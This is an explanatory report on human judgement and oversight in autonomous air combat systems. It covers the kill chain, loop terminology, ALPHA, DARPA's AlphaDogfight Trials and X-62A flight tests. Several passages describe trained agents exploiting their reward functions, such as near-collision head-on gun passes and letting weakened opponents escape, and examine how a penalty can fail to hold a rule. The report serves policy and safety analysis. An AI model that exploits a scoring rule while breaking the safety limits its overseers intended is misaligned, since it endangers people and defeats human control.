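# Human judgement and oversight in autonomous air combat systems

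## What human judgement means when software flies the fighter

An autonomous air combat system is a combat aircraft in which software does part of a fighter crew's work. The software assesses the situation, chooses manoeuvres or tactics and, in some designs, selects targets. Engineers call this software an AI agent. Such agents have flown full-size fighters in tests, with a safety pilot aboard who can switch the agent off and take control. The US Air Force is also flight-testing drone wingmen, uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed jets under a person's direction. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) writes that these drones are meant to enlarge the fighter fleet and reduce the danger to pilots, at a lower cost than today's jets.

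Governments that develop fighters flown by software often say that people will keep control of the use of force, or at least exercise judgement over it. Whether people do so depends on which decision is meant and when someone makes it. A jet can turn on its own without harming anyone, but launching a missile may well kill someone, and a good deal happens before the launch.

### From first contact to last look

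The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain. If an unknown aircraft appears fifty miles from two fighters on patrol, it is too far away for a pilot to see. Finding it, fixing its position and tracking its movement are mostly jobs for radar and fixed software, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance.

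Next, a person or software must identify the contact. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), a doctrine manual, defines combat identification as a description of a detected object accurate enough to support a decision to engage. The manual sets three levels of identification: classifying the contact as friend, foe or neutral, establishing the type of aircraft, and trying to determine its intent. Under the manual, electronic methods are preferred because they are the quickest and most reliable. Software, whether fixed or learned, can handle much of the first two levels. Intent is harder to determine, because an aircraft flying straight at a patrol may be attacking it or may be lost.

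The decision to attack comes next. It is constrained by the rules of engagement, which are orders defining when, against whom and how forces may use force. The person who decides need not be in the cockpit. Where identification is difficult, the lowest level with authority to engage may be a radar control centre on the ground, according to the same manual. Software can advise on the decision. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes learned models that estimate the zone in which a missile can reach its target and help a pilot time the launch. Software could technically make the decision to attack as well.

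Many missiles guide themselves to the target after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classifies certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous weapons because a person has selected the target and the missile only engages that target. Once such a missile is fired, the person can no longer reverse the decision. Either a pilot or software can then use the sensors to judge whether the missile hit and whether a second shot is necessary.

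Several aircraft can share the six steps. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an air-power think tank, urged the Air Force to build kill chains out of separate systems that battle managers combine during the fight. One aircraft might then detect the target, another shoot, and an officer aboard a third give the order. It makes little sense then to ask whether "the aircraft" is under human control.

The military case for taking people out of some steps is largely that they cause delay. In a passage reprinted in the Air Force manual, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth describes the first six months of the war in Afghanistan. New links had cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it, in some cases from hours to minutes, but an overloaded approval process added delay again, and some fast-moving targets escaped. The manual's remedy is to leave decisions to people closer to the fight. Handing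 those decisions to software is a different remedy, and the Afghan experience is no evidence that it would work better.

### How an agent learns to fight

Air combat makes very different demands within and beyond visual range. Within visual range, pilots can see each other, and the outcome depends on decisions made in seconds and on where each aircraft's nose points. In the simulated dogfights of *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent works the control surfaces and throttle and fires the cannon. Beyond visual range, crews fight with sensors and missiles, often across tens of miles. They have more time to decide when to close, shoot or turn away, but everything they know about the opponent comes from sensors.

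Most agents in this field learn their tactics through reinforcement learning, or trial and error, rather than following tactics written by people. The agent starts with more or less random actions in a simulator. People write a scoring rule, called the reward function, that adds points for good results and subtracts them for bad ones. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

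In *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, the score is a weighted sum:

$$r_i = \sum_j w_j\, r_{i,j}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is aircraft $i$'s score on item $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight the designer gives that item. The items include distance, altitude, speed, survival, missile evasion, the outcome of each missile, and a penalty for firing twice at the same target. A weight of zero switches an item off. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for a victory and subtracts 1,000 for a defeat. It adds smaller terms for a good position and for staying clear of missiles, because an agent scored only at the end explores poorly and trains unstably.

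These numbers are judgements about what matters, whether or not their designers think of them that way. In the dogfight simulation, an agent loses 5 points for crashing or being shot down and 0.1 for each shot, so fifty shots carry the same penalty as losing the aircraft. None of the items listed for *BVR Sim* rewards an agent for holding fire when it cannot tell what it is looking at. Identification is hardly a problem in a simulated battle of red against blue, but it may be the hardest part of the job over a real border.

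Dantas and colleagues, working in Brazil, show how much can hang on the scoring rule. They trained agents for fights of two F-16s against two, beginning head-on at 20 to 60 nautical miles. In informal early tests they rewarded each aircraft for its own success, for example for closing on an opponent. The agents then pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. So the researchers scored the team. The main term of the new reward, in slightly simplified notation, is

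$$r = \frac{1}{n_B n_R}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\rho_{ij}-\beta_{ij}}{180^\circ}$$

where $n_B$ and $n_R$ count the blue and red aircraft, $\beta_{ij}$ is the angle between blue aircraft $i$'s nose and red aircraft $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the angle between the red nose and the blue aircraft. With one aircraft a side, a blue fighter directly behind a fleeing red one scores 1, a head-on meeting scores 0, and a blue fighter with red on its tail scores −1. A further term pays for having the speed to use a good angle. After 500,000 training steps, which took the best of four algorithms between six and seven hours, the agents were covering each other although no one had programmed them to cooperate. The early tests were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that team scoring is better in general. They are quite good evidence that a reasonable-looking score can produce tactics no pilot would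 want.

### Where people come in

People can exercise judgement over an autonomous air combat system when they specify its task, train it, test it, set the limits of a mission, authorise a shot, supervise the flight, and review what happened.

Specifying the task means deciding what to leave to the agent. The Brazilian fighter runs on a behaviour tree, a chart of fixed rules in order of priority, and the researchers replaced only its engagement node with the agent. Rules still handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base, and a higher-priority rule can cut the agent off. The agent outputs a heading and an airspeed, which the aircraft holds for about five seconds. It cannot launch a missile, and that restriction limits it more than anything in its training.

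Human judgement enters training through the reward function, as described above, or through examples. Dantas and colleagues used examples instead of a reward function, training models to attack a ground target by imitating 30 simulator flights by a Brazilian Air Force pilot. The training data therefore reflected that pilot's judgement and habits.

In testing, people decide whether the result is good enough. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings of the two-against-two fights and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. Their opinion is useful, but the test was easy. All the fights were simulated, at constant altitude, against opponents that followed fixed rules, and the researchers warn that an agent may overfit to such a predictable enemy. US policy, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for realistic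 tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.

The same directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek further input from the operator. For some weapons, people exercise nearly all their judgement when they set these limits. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars without anyone approving each target, so whoever launches it must think carefully about where and when to do so.

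When most people talk about human control, they mean that a person authorises the shot, and whether that happens can depend on policy as much as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. Another user, or the same one under other orders, might drop that requirement.

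Supervising the system in flight means watching it and being able to stop it, which requires a display that a trained operator can read and a procedure for switching functions off. Review after the flight requires records. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June 2026 that would mandate such records. Systems would have to log the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses.

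A system can involve plenty of human judgement at one of these points and none at another. Pilots' ideas of teamwork shaped the Brazilian agents, and pilots assessed the agents' performance, but nobody supervised the agents or approved their actions during a fight. By contrast, a pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile judges the specific target at the time of launch, but nobody supervises the missile afterwards.

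### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for this is much coarser. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three groups. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select and attack targets while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input. The Congressional Research Service matches these labels to the categories of the US directive.

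DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to give up the labels "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop," and his first reason is that nobody can say which loop they refer to. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control steers and sets the speed, so she is in the loop of driving but only on the loop of keeping a distance from the car ahead. Drone wingmen raise the same problem. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, compared the pilot of the crewed jet to someone "calling plays" for a formation. It is unclear whether calling the play puts that pilot in the loop for a missile that a wingman fires two minutes later. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, a former judge, argues that a person is always in the loop because people write the code and decide to deploy the machine,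 but on that reading the label could never exclude anything.

The labels also don't show what a person in each position can actually do. The clearest limit is time. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies each target, which should count as being in the loop. But a former operator described pressing a button to authorise the weapon in a window close to the limit of human reaction time. A person may also lack information. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on gives a command without exercising judgement. A pilot may have enough time and a clear picture but no authority to engage, if that authority sits with a control centre on the ground. Both *Losing Humanity* and a follow-up briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2013) count a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is technically on the loop but supervises so little that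 they are effectively out of it.

DiNapoli also complains that the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An aircraft display can mislead in the same way, and counting the people in the loop would not reveal the problem.

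The labels are still useful when they are applied to a specific function. The claim "a person is in the loop for missile release" can be checked, but official statements tend to use broader phrases, such as "a human-in-the-loop aircraft", that cannot be.

### The legal duties and two phrases

The law of war places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

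In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence said that proportionality and distinction would be especially hard for a machine to assess, but that an attack without human authorisation "would be entirely legal" if the system assessed them properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that proportionality has no tipping point for a program to find. Somebody has to weigh lives against military advantage and answer for the result. The Ministry was more confident about uncluttered surroundings where targets are easy to tell apart. Air combat far from civilian traffic fits that description better than a strike on a town does, although identifying aircraft beyond visual range is still not simple.

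Most of the policy debate now centres on two phrases that appeared within half a year of each other. The first, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, dated 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the directive keeps the wording, which does not require a person to approve every engagement. The second, "meaningful human control", comes from an April 2013 paper by the group Article 36, which replied to the British doctrine note and asked for such control "over individual attacks". The phrase's exact meaning is still disputed. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that the phrase was spreading without "over individual attacks", so people could apply it to a whole weapon system, some of its functions or a single attack.

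## ALPHA and the AlphaDogfight Trials: pilots as teachers and opponents in simulation

Pilots coached software agents and lost to them in simulators before such agents flew full-size fighters. In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, lost one simulated missile fight after another to ALPHA, an agent he had helped to improve. In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat a serving F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gunfights at the end of a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials.

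Both agents are old by now, but developers still face the problem of getting a pilot's knowledge into software. ALPHA's developers wrote that knowledge down as rules, while Lockheed Martin's team in the AlphaDogfight Trials turned it mostly into scores.

### ALPHA: rules that a pilot can read

Psibernetix, a company that the engineer Nicholas Ernest had recently founded, began work on ALPHA in May 2015 with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe ALPHA's first role as playing the enemy for pilots in training. All its fights took place beyond visual range. In the mission they analyse, ALPHA commands four red fighters against two blue ones that start 54 nautical miles away. Blue has longer-ranged missiles and the support of a radar aircraft with all-round coverage. ALPHA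 has more fighters, but it must rely on their own sensors, which are noisy and sometimes fail, and it is not told how many enemy aircraft it faces.

ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, in which a distance can be partly "close" and partly "far". An ordinary rule needs a sharp boundary, such as "if the enemy is within 20 miles, evade". Suppose that a threat at 30 miles counts as one-quarter close and three-quarters far, and that the rules set an aircraft's defensiveness at 90 per cent for a close threat and 10 per cent for a far one. Weighting the two values by those shares gives a defensiveness of 30 per cent. ALPHA's real rules have the same form. Under one of them, ALPHA fires a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the mission's record of accurate shots is very high.

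The mission has over 150 inputs, and a single table would need a rule for every combination. Even ten inputs with three terms each would take $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules. ALPHA's designers therefore split the fight into small decisions and joined them in a tree. Nine tables with two inputs each could handle the same ten inputs with 81 rules, but the tree may miss an interaction between inputs on different branches.

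A second program, called EVE, tunes the tree by simulated evolution. It creates versions of ALPHA with different rules, thresholds, formations and boundaries for words like "close". Each version flies the mission in its own copy of the simulator, at first against the laboratory's older control program and later against fixed versions of ALPHA. EVE scores them, combines the better ones into a new generation and repeats the process. A cheap desktop computer was powerful enough to run it.

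People still decided what counted as good flying. Ernest and Cohen found that a score that only rewarded kills and punished misses and losses was too crude, because a narrow escape would count the same as a win in which no red aircraft was ever in danger. So the score also falls continuously as each red fighter becomes more defensive. One tactic the process produced is a pincer. A red fighter on one flank fires a missile early enough for the target to escape, but only by turning away from it. A red fighter on the other flank then shoots at the target, which has lost its best escape route.

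Lee's contribution was partly tactical. He had been an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from ground radar stations and radar aircraft. He had also taught the tactics of mock enemies and flown in several types of fighter. He noticed that the first generation of ALPHA held its own but that both sides usually took heavy losses. He and the company then worked out tactics to offset red's weaker missiles and exploit blue's mistakes. *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016) explains that the developers could enter such advice directly, as defined terms and if-then rules that used them. The revised version beat a computer-flown blue side with few losses or none.

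Lee then flew the blue side himself. He easily beat the laboratory's older program, but he never scored a kill against the mature ALPHA, which shot him down every time. He told Reilly that sessions lasting hours left him "washed out".

That is a good reference for a training opponent, and Lee's easy wins over the older program suggest that the four-to-two odds alone do not explain his defeats. But it is weak evidence that ALPHA was better than a fighter pilot. Lee was fighting tactics he had helped to write, and he and five others wrote the paper that reports the result. The paper does not give the number of fights and leaves formal results to later publications. Reilly adds that ALPHA later beat other experts, even with its aircraft deliberately handicapped, but again gives no scores. No one in these missions had to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

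ALPHA's more lasting merit may be that people can inspect it. Ernest and Cohen explain that engineers can translate its rules into formal logic and use a checking program to test a required property for all possible starting conditions at once. If a commander forbade a certain kind of shot, engineers could in principle search for any situation in which the rules would still produce it. However, reading the rules is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because evolution also changes the range of values that the words cover. Lee might have meant ten miles by "close", but after enough generations the word could cover twenty, which would change the meaning of his rule without changing its wording.

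### Eight teams and one simulated F-16

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a warm-up for Air Combat Evolution, through which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to raise pilots' trust in combat autonomy. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the account of the organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events. The main question was whether anyone could teach an agent to dogfight at all.

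DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. One of the companies had four people. The teams started in September 2019, and their agents fought APL's agents in trials in November and January. By the second trial, four months in, the leading agents were flying something like the basic manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn. After the pandemic delayed the final, the organisers added a round in May 2020 in which the teams' agents fought each other.

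Every agent flew an F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source program that models the physics of flight. The agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that an agent could read its own position, speed and attitude, and its opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining health, all without sensor error. Agents therefore never had to search for their opponent or guess which way it was turning.

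The gun was just as clean. It fired no bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide that ran from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its opponent's nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000-d}{2500}.$$

This is zero at 3,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so an aircraft benefited from keeping its nose on an oncoming opponent for as long as possible. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

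### What pilots put into Lockheed Martin's agent

The simulator rewarded an agent only for inflicting damage, which an untrained agent moving at random rarely does. Lockheed Martin's team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, and fighter pilots helped decide which steps to reward.

The best example is the control zone. Pilots use the term for a region behind an opponent, about 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000, from which the opponent cannot dislodge the pursuer. The team trained one sub-skill to reach this zone. Its reward function gave the agent points for pointing at the opponent from behind and for closing in from behind, and penalized it for letting the opponent do the same, flying too low, or coming so close that it would overshoot.

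Two more sub-skills learned to shoot from any direction, including head-on. One received a larger reward for close, damaging shots. The other received the same reward at any range within the gun's reach, so it learned to hold a scoring position even when that brought few points. Ten times a second, a selector chose which of the three sub-skills flew the aircraft. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of the sub-skills, and the team kept adjusting the reward functions until it was satisfied with the behaviour.

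Expert knowledge was also built into the opponents used in training. APL's simplest practice agent flew straight and level. A better one, meant to resemble a novice pilot, followed the kind of rules pilots learn, such as slowing down sharply when an attacker closes from behind so that the attacker flies past. Lockheed Martin's agent trained against itself and thirty other opponents. It began with easy scripted opponents and, once it was winning more than half its fights, moved on to harder ones, some of which imitated rival teams. Training then focused on the opponents it still struggled against.

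Not all of this worked as intended. Fights between the shooting sub-skills ended too quickly to provide much useful experience, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health in training. In the tournament final, Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's but from farther away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet to set up the next exchange while Heron's kept firing. Pope and colleagues suspect that training with extra health had led their agent to favour its future position over immediate damage. They had also left the opponent's health out of its inputs, so it would let a nearly beaten opponent go. Nobody chose that behaviour, and no pilot would have thought to question the technical convenience that led to it, because it could not be seen in a playback.

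DeMay and colleagues warn more generally that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour their designers never intended, and that they keep an agent from finding solutions the experts did not foresee. APL trained its own strongest agent through self-play, in which an agent fights earlier copies of itself, and a curriculum that starts with easy tasks and gradually moves towards the real one. This takes pilots' opinions out of the reward but not out of the training, since somebody has to design the curriculum.

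### The final and the head-on pass

The final event ran from 18 to 20 August 2020 on a public livestream. The competitors' agents fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four met in knockout matches of 20 fights each. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the championship match.

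Heron's agent then fought a pilot known publicly only by his call sign, Banger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. He wore a virtual-reality headset and flew five fights from neutral starting positions at different altitudes, and the agent won all five. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

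Heron's agent won mostly on the first pass. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two closed, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, and it also makes sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

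Banger explained afterwards that the agent did not share the rules and habits he had learned in training. He followed the rules at first, then tried to learn how the agent fought, and lasted longer in each round. In the last round he manoeuvred hard out of the agent's plane of turn and survived the early passes, but he never hit the agent.

A US Navy squadron commander explained in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that Navy training forbids head-on gun shots because of the collision risk. Most aviators therefore never form the habit of taking them or, presumably, of expecting them. He estimated that in a real head-on pass the gun would be in range for about three seconds, during which a pilot must track, judge and shoot while avoiding the other aircraft, and he thought it a poor shot for a person. He counted 15 valid uses of the gun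 by the agent and none by Banger. He was also impressed by how efficiently the agent used its speed and altitude, and said he would welcome such software in his own cockpit as an aid to using weapons.

The pilots therefore learned that some of what they thought of as tactics was safety regulation. Whether the head-on pass is a good tactic is a separate question. It was almost certain to look good in the trials, because a near miss had no consequences for the agent.

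### Pricing in a pilot's rule

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can either make a head-on pass or manoeuvre for a position behind its opponent. It gains 1 point for a kill, loses 1 if the opponent shoots it down, and scores 0 otherwise. The head-on pass brings a kill 70 per cent of the time and a loss 20 per cent of the time. Manoeuvring brings a kill 45 per cent of the time and a loss 15 per cent. The pass therefore earns an average of 0.50 points and manoeuvring earns 0.30, so training will push the agent towards the pass.

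Now a pilot watches the recordings and objects that the head-on pass comes within 500 feet of the other aircraft 60 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for manoeuvring. The designers add a penalty $c$ for each such breach, and the expected score becomes

$$V = p_{\text{kill}} - p_{\text{loss}} - c\,p_{\text{breach}}.$$

| Penalty $c$ | Head-on pass | Manoeuvring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
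| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

A penalty of 0.2 does not change which option the agent prefers. The two options score equally at a penalty of about 0.36, and above that the agent manoeuvres. A penalty of 1 makes a breach as bad as losing the aircraft and appears to solve the problem.

The problem may return. Suppose further training improves the agent's aim until the head-on pass ends in a kill 95 per cent of the time and a loss 3 per cent. With the penalty still at 1, the pass is now worth 0.32 and manoeuvring 0.25, so the agent goes back to the head-on pass. The pilot stated a rule, but the reward function only deducts from the agent's score for breaking it, and a good enough agent can still score higher by doing so. A much higher penalty would deter the head-on pass for longer but might teach the agent to avoid its opponent altogether.

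A rule that must never be broken is safer outside the agent. Dantas and colleagues, for example, left collision avoidance to fixed rules that could override their agent. But not every rule that pilots follow should be fixed this way. A ban that protects trainees from each other could be a handicap in war, and an enemy who knew of it could exploit it. Pilots are better placed than the engineers who set the weights to judge which rules guard against a real danger and which should apply only in peacetime.

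Ben Bell, Heron's senior machine learning engineer, told Sandboxx News (*AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*) that the company's agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk, and would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill in a neutral head-on pass. He said that Heron could make the agent value its own safety more, which might reassure pilots, but that a tactic can frighten them and still be effective. That is a fair point, but few air forces would risk an expensive jet in a near-collision for little better than an even chance of a kill, and the contest gave Heron no reason to avoid that risk.

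### Showing and comparing instead of scoring

Pilots can teach a model by flying and letting it learn to imitate them, without having to express what they know as rules or numbers. A Brazilian Air Force pilot did this for Dantas and colleagues. A pilot who keeps 500 feet away supplies examples of keeping that distance, so nobody has to guess how heavily to penalise a near miss. But demonstrations cover only the situations the pilot got into, so an agent that drifts into one he always avoided has no example to follow. An agent that learned only from Banger's training flights would presumably have been as unprepared for Heron's head-on attack as Banger was.

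Pilots can also compare. In preference learning, a person watches two recordings, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm looks for a reward function $R$ that makes them likely. A common model is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose two passes have the same result, but one comes within 100 feet of the opponent and the other stays 600 feet away. If pilots choose the wider pass nine times out of ten, the model assigns it a reward that is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The pilots' choices determine the penalty for the near miss, so they don't have to give a number themselves. Lockheed Martin's experts did something similar informally when they watched playbacks and the engineers changed the rewards in response. The formal method lets engineers count the judgements and see where pilots disagree. But it can't distinguish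 a bad tactic from an unfamiliar one, and pilots who had never seen a head-on gun attack work might well have rejected it.

Either kind of feedback would be more useful with an explanation of what the agent was doing. With ALPHA, a pilot can see the rules that led to a shot. Lockheed Martin's agent is harder to explain, but Pope and colleagues could plot which sub-skill was in control at each moment of a fight. From this plot, a pilot could at least object that the agent had given up its position to shoot too early. The pilot still couldn't tell why the selector switched sub-skills, because the selector is a neural network with thousands of units.

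### Did the agent beat a human pilot?

The agent beat the human pilot in all five fights, and luck is a poor explanation. If the two were equally good, the agent would win five in a row only about one time in 32, and a second team's agent managed the same score. Tests still need to establish how much of the advantage came from flying and how much from the set-up.

Much of the agent's advantage came from receiving the opponent's exact position and motion fifty times a second. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight, because pilots watch for tiny changes that give away the next move. To reduce the agent's advantage, the organisers had current and former pilots help design Banger's headset display. It was meant to match the agent's data, and an icon pointed to the opponent when it was out of view.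 But Banger still had to look at the display and interpret it.

The gun also favoured the agent. The simulation had no bullets in flight, so the shooter did not need to aim ahead of the target and only had to hold the nose within one degree of it, which software does very well. Bell himself said that the set-up put the human at a disadvantage. It did help Banger in one respect, because he did not feel the last fight's long turns at nine times the force of gravity, which would have exhausted him in a real jet.

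It is also uncertain how far results from the simulator would carry over to other equipment. Lockheed Martin's team found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The outputs differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently, and the difference grew as the agent made fifty decisions a second. The team fixed this by training with fewer decimal places. Errors in a real radar could surely change the outcome of a fight too.

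The contest also left out nearly everything that makes the use of force a matter of judgement. Both sides knew that the other aircraft was hostile and alone, and that they were free to shoot. The Navy commander pointed out that rules of engagement played no part. The 5–0 result is good evidence that an agent can control an aircraft in a gunfight when it has perfect information, but not about when an agent should open fire.

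The organisers conceded much of this. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, spoke of a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), and DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the unrealistic features. Javorsek's main reply, reported by Aviation Today (2020), was that the trials were about trust in AI, whoever won. He wanted the agent to earn a fighter pilot's respect.

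That is stronger evidence against the charge of exaggeration than for the programme's larger aim. A pilot can respect an opponent that charges head-on and still not want it as a wingman, and the respect came from a fight in which the agent ignored the rules that keep wingmen alive. DARPA left measuring pilots' trust to the next phase. Javorsek estimated that even a finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16. Test flights came much sooner, and Johns Hopkins APL describes one in which the Secretary of the Air Force sat in the cockpit of an F-16 while an agent flew it.

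## The X-62A and the Gripen E: AI agents flown with a pilot aboard

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme put learning agents in control of a real fighter in December 2022, a little over two years after the simulated contests. The aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It is also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) because engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. In May 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab gave an agent control of a Gripen E, a fighter already in series production. Both aircraft carried a pilot who could take over.

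### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft first. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in a statement carried by SpaceWar that the X-62A let the team skip this phase and save a year or more. Agents from four developers flew the jet: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL, the organiser of the AlphaDogfight Trials.

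Defense News dates the first test flights to December 2022 and April 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks dogfighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives a total of 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, but Defense News and Kohler include the dogfights in the total.

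The development cycle began in simulation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents learned from billions of simulated engagements rather than from reports of pilots' fights. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes running millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league where the best agents met ever stronger opponents. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the agents had not learned the rules pilots follow in combat training. The team had to add these limits before anyone flew with the agents.

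The agents then went through safety checks before flight. Shield AI expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. These percentages were requirements for flight and do not measure how the agents performed against a person in the air. The company's engineers also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls, the loads it put on the airframe and how accurately it used the gun. They then connected the software to real aircraft hardware on the ground, because a program that works on a developer's computer may run late or misread a signal on the jet's computer.

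Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents to compare them. The dogfights began with the X-62A defending. Presumably this was safer because the attacker, a human pilot, largely decided how close the two aircraft came. The agents attacked only afterwards, in engagements that included nose-to-nose passes. Students at the Test Pilot School had a large part in designing the tests.

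After landing, the test pilots and engineers reviewed the flight. Shield AI says they asked, among other things, whether the agent had made the right decision at the right time and whether a pilot could anticipate what it would do. The engineers then changed the software and flew again. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said a revised agent could be flying within hours. Crews loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off.

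In debriefs after early flights, the pilots said that Shield AI's agent closed too aggressively when it went in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance, so that the agent would slow down as it got nearer. The engineers added this constraint to training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved at once. It gives no figures and has an interest in reporting success. The fault is still believable, because an agent trained against simulated aircraft has never had to account for a human pilot's unease at a close approach.

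### How a training rule becomes a limit

The rules for practice dogfights exist because people have died without them. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. In training, anyone in a fight can call "knock it off", and everyone stops manoeuvring against each other. Shield AI lists two conditions for making that call in the X-62A tests: descending below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Both limits were much stricter than those of the AlphaDogfight Trials, where an aircraft could descend to 1,000 feet and near misses were not penalised.

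The altitude floor gives the pilots time to intervene. A jet diving vertically at 600 miles per hour would take about eleven seconds to fall 10,000 feet, but just over one second to fall 1,000. A pilot can do almost nothing in one second, but eleven seconds is long enough to notice that something is wrong, switch the agent off and probably pull out of the dive.

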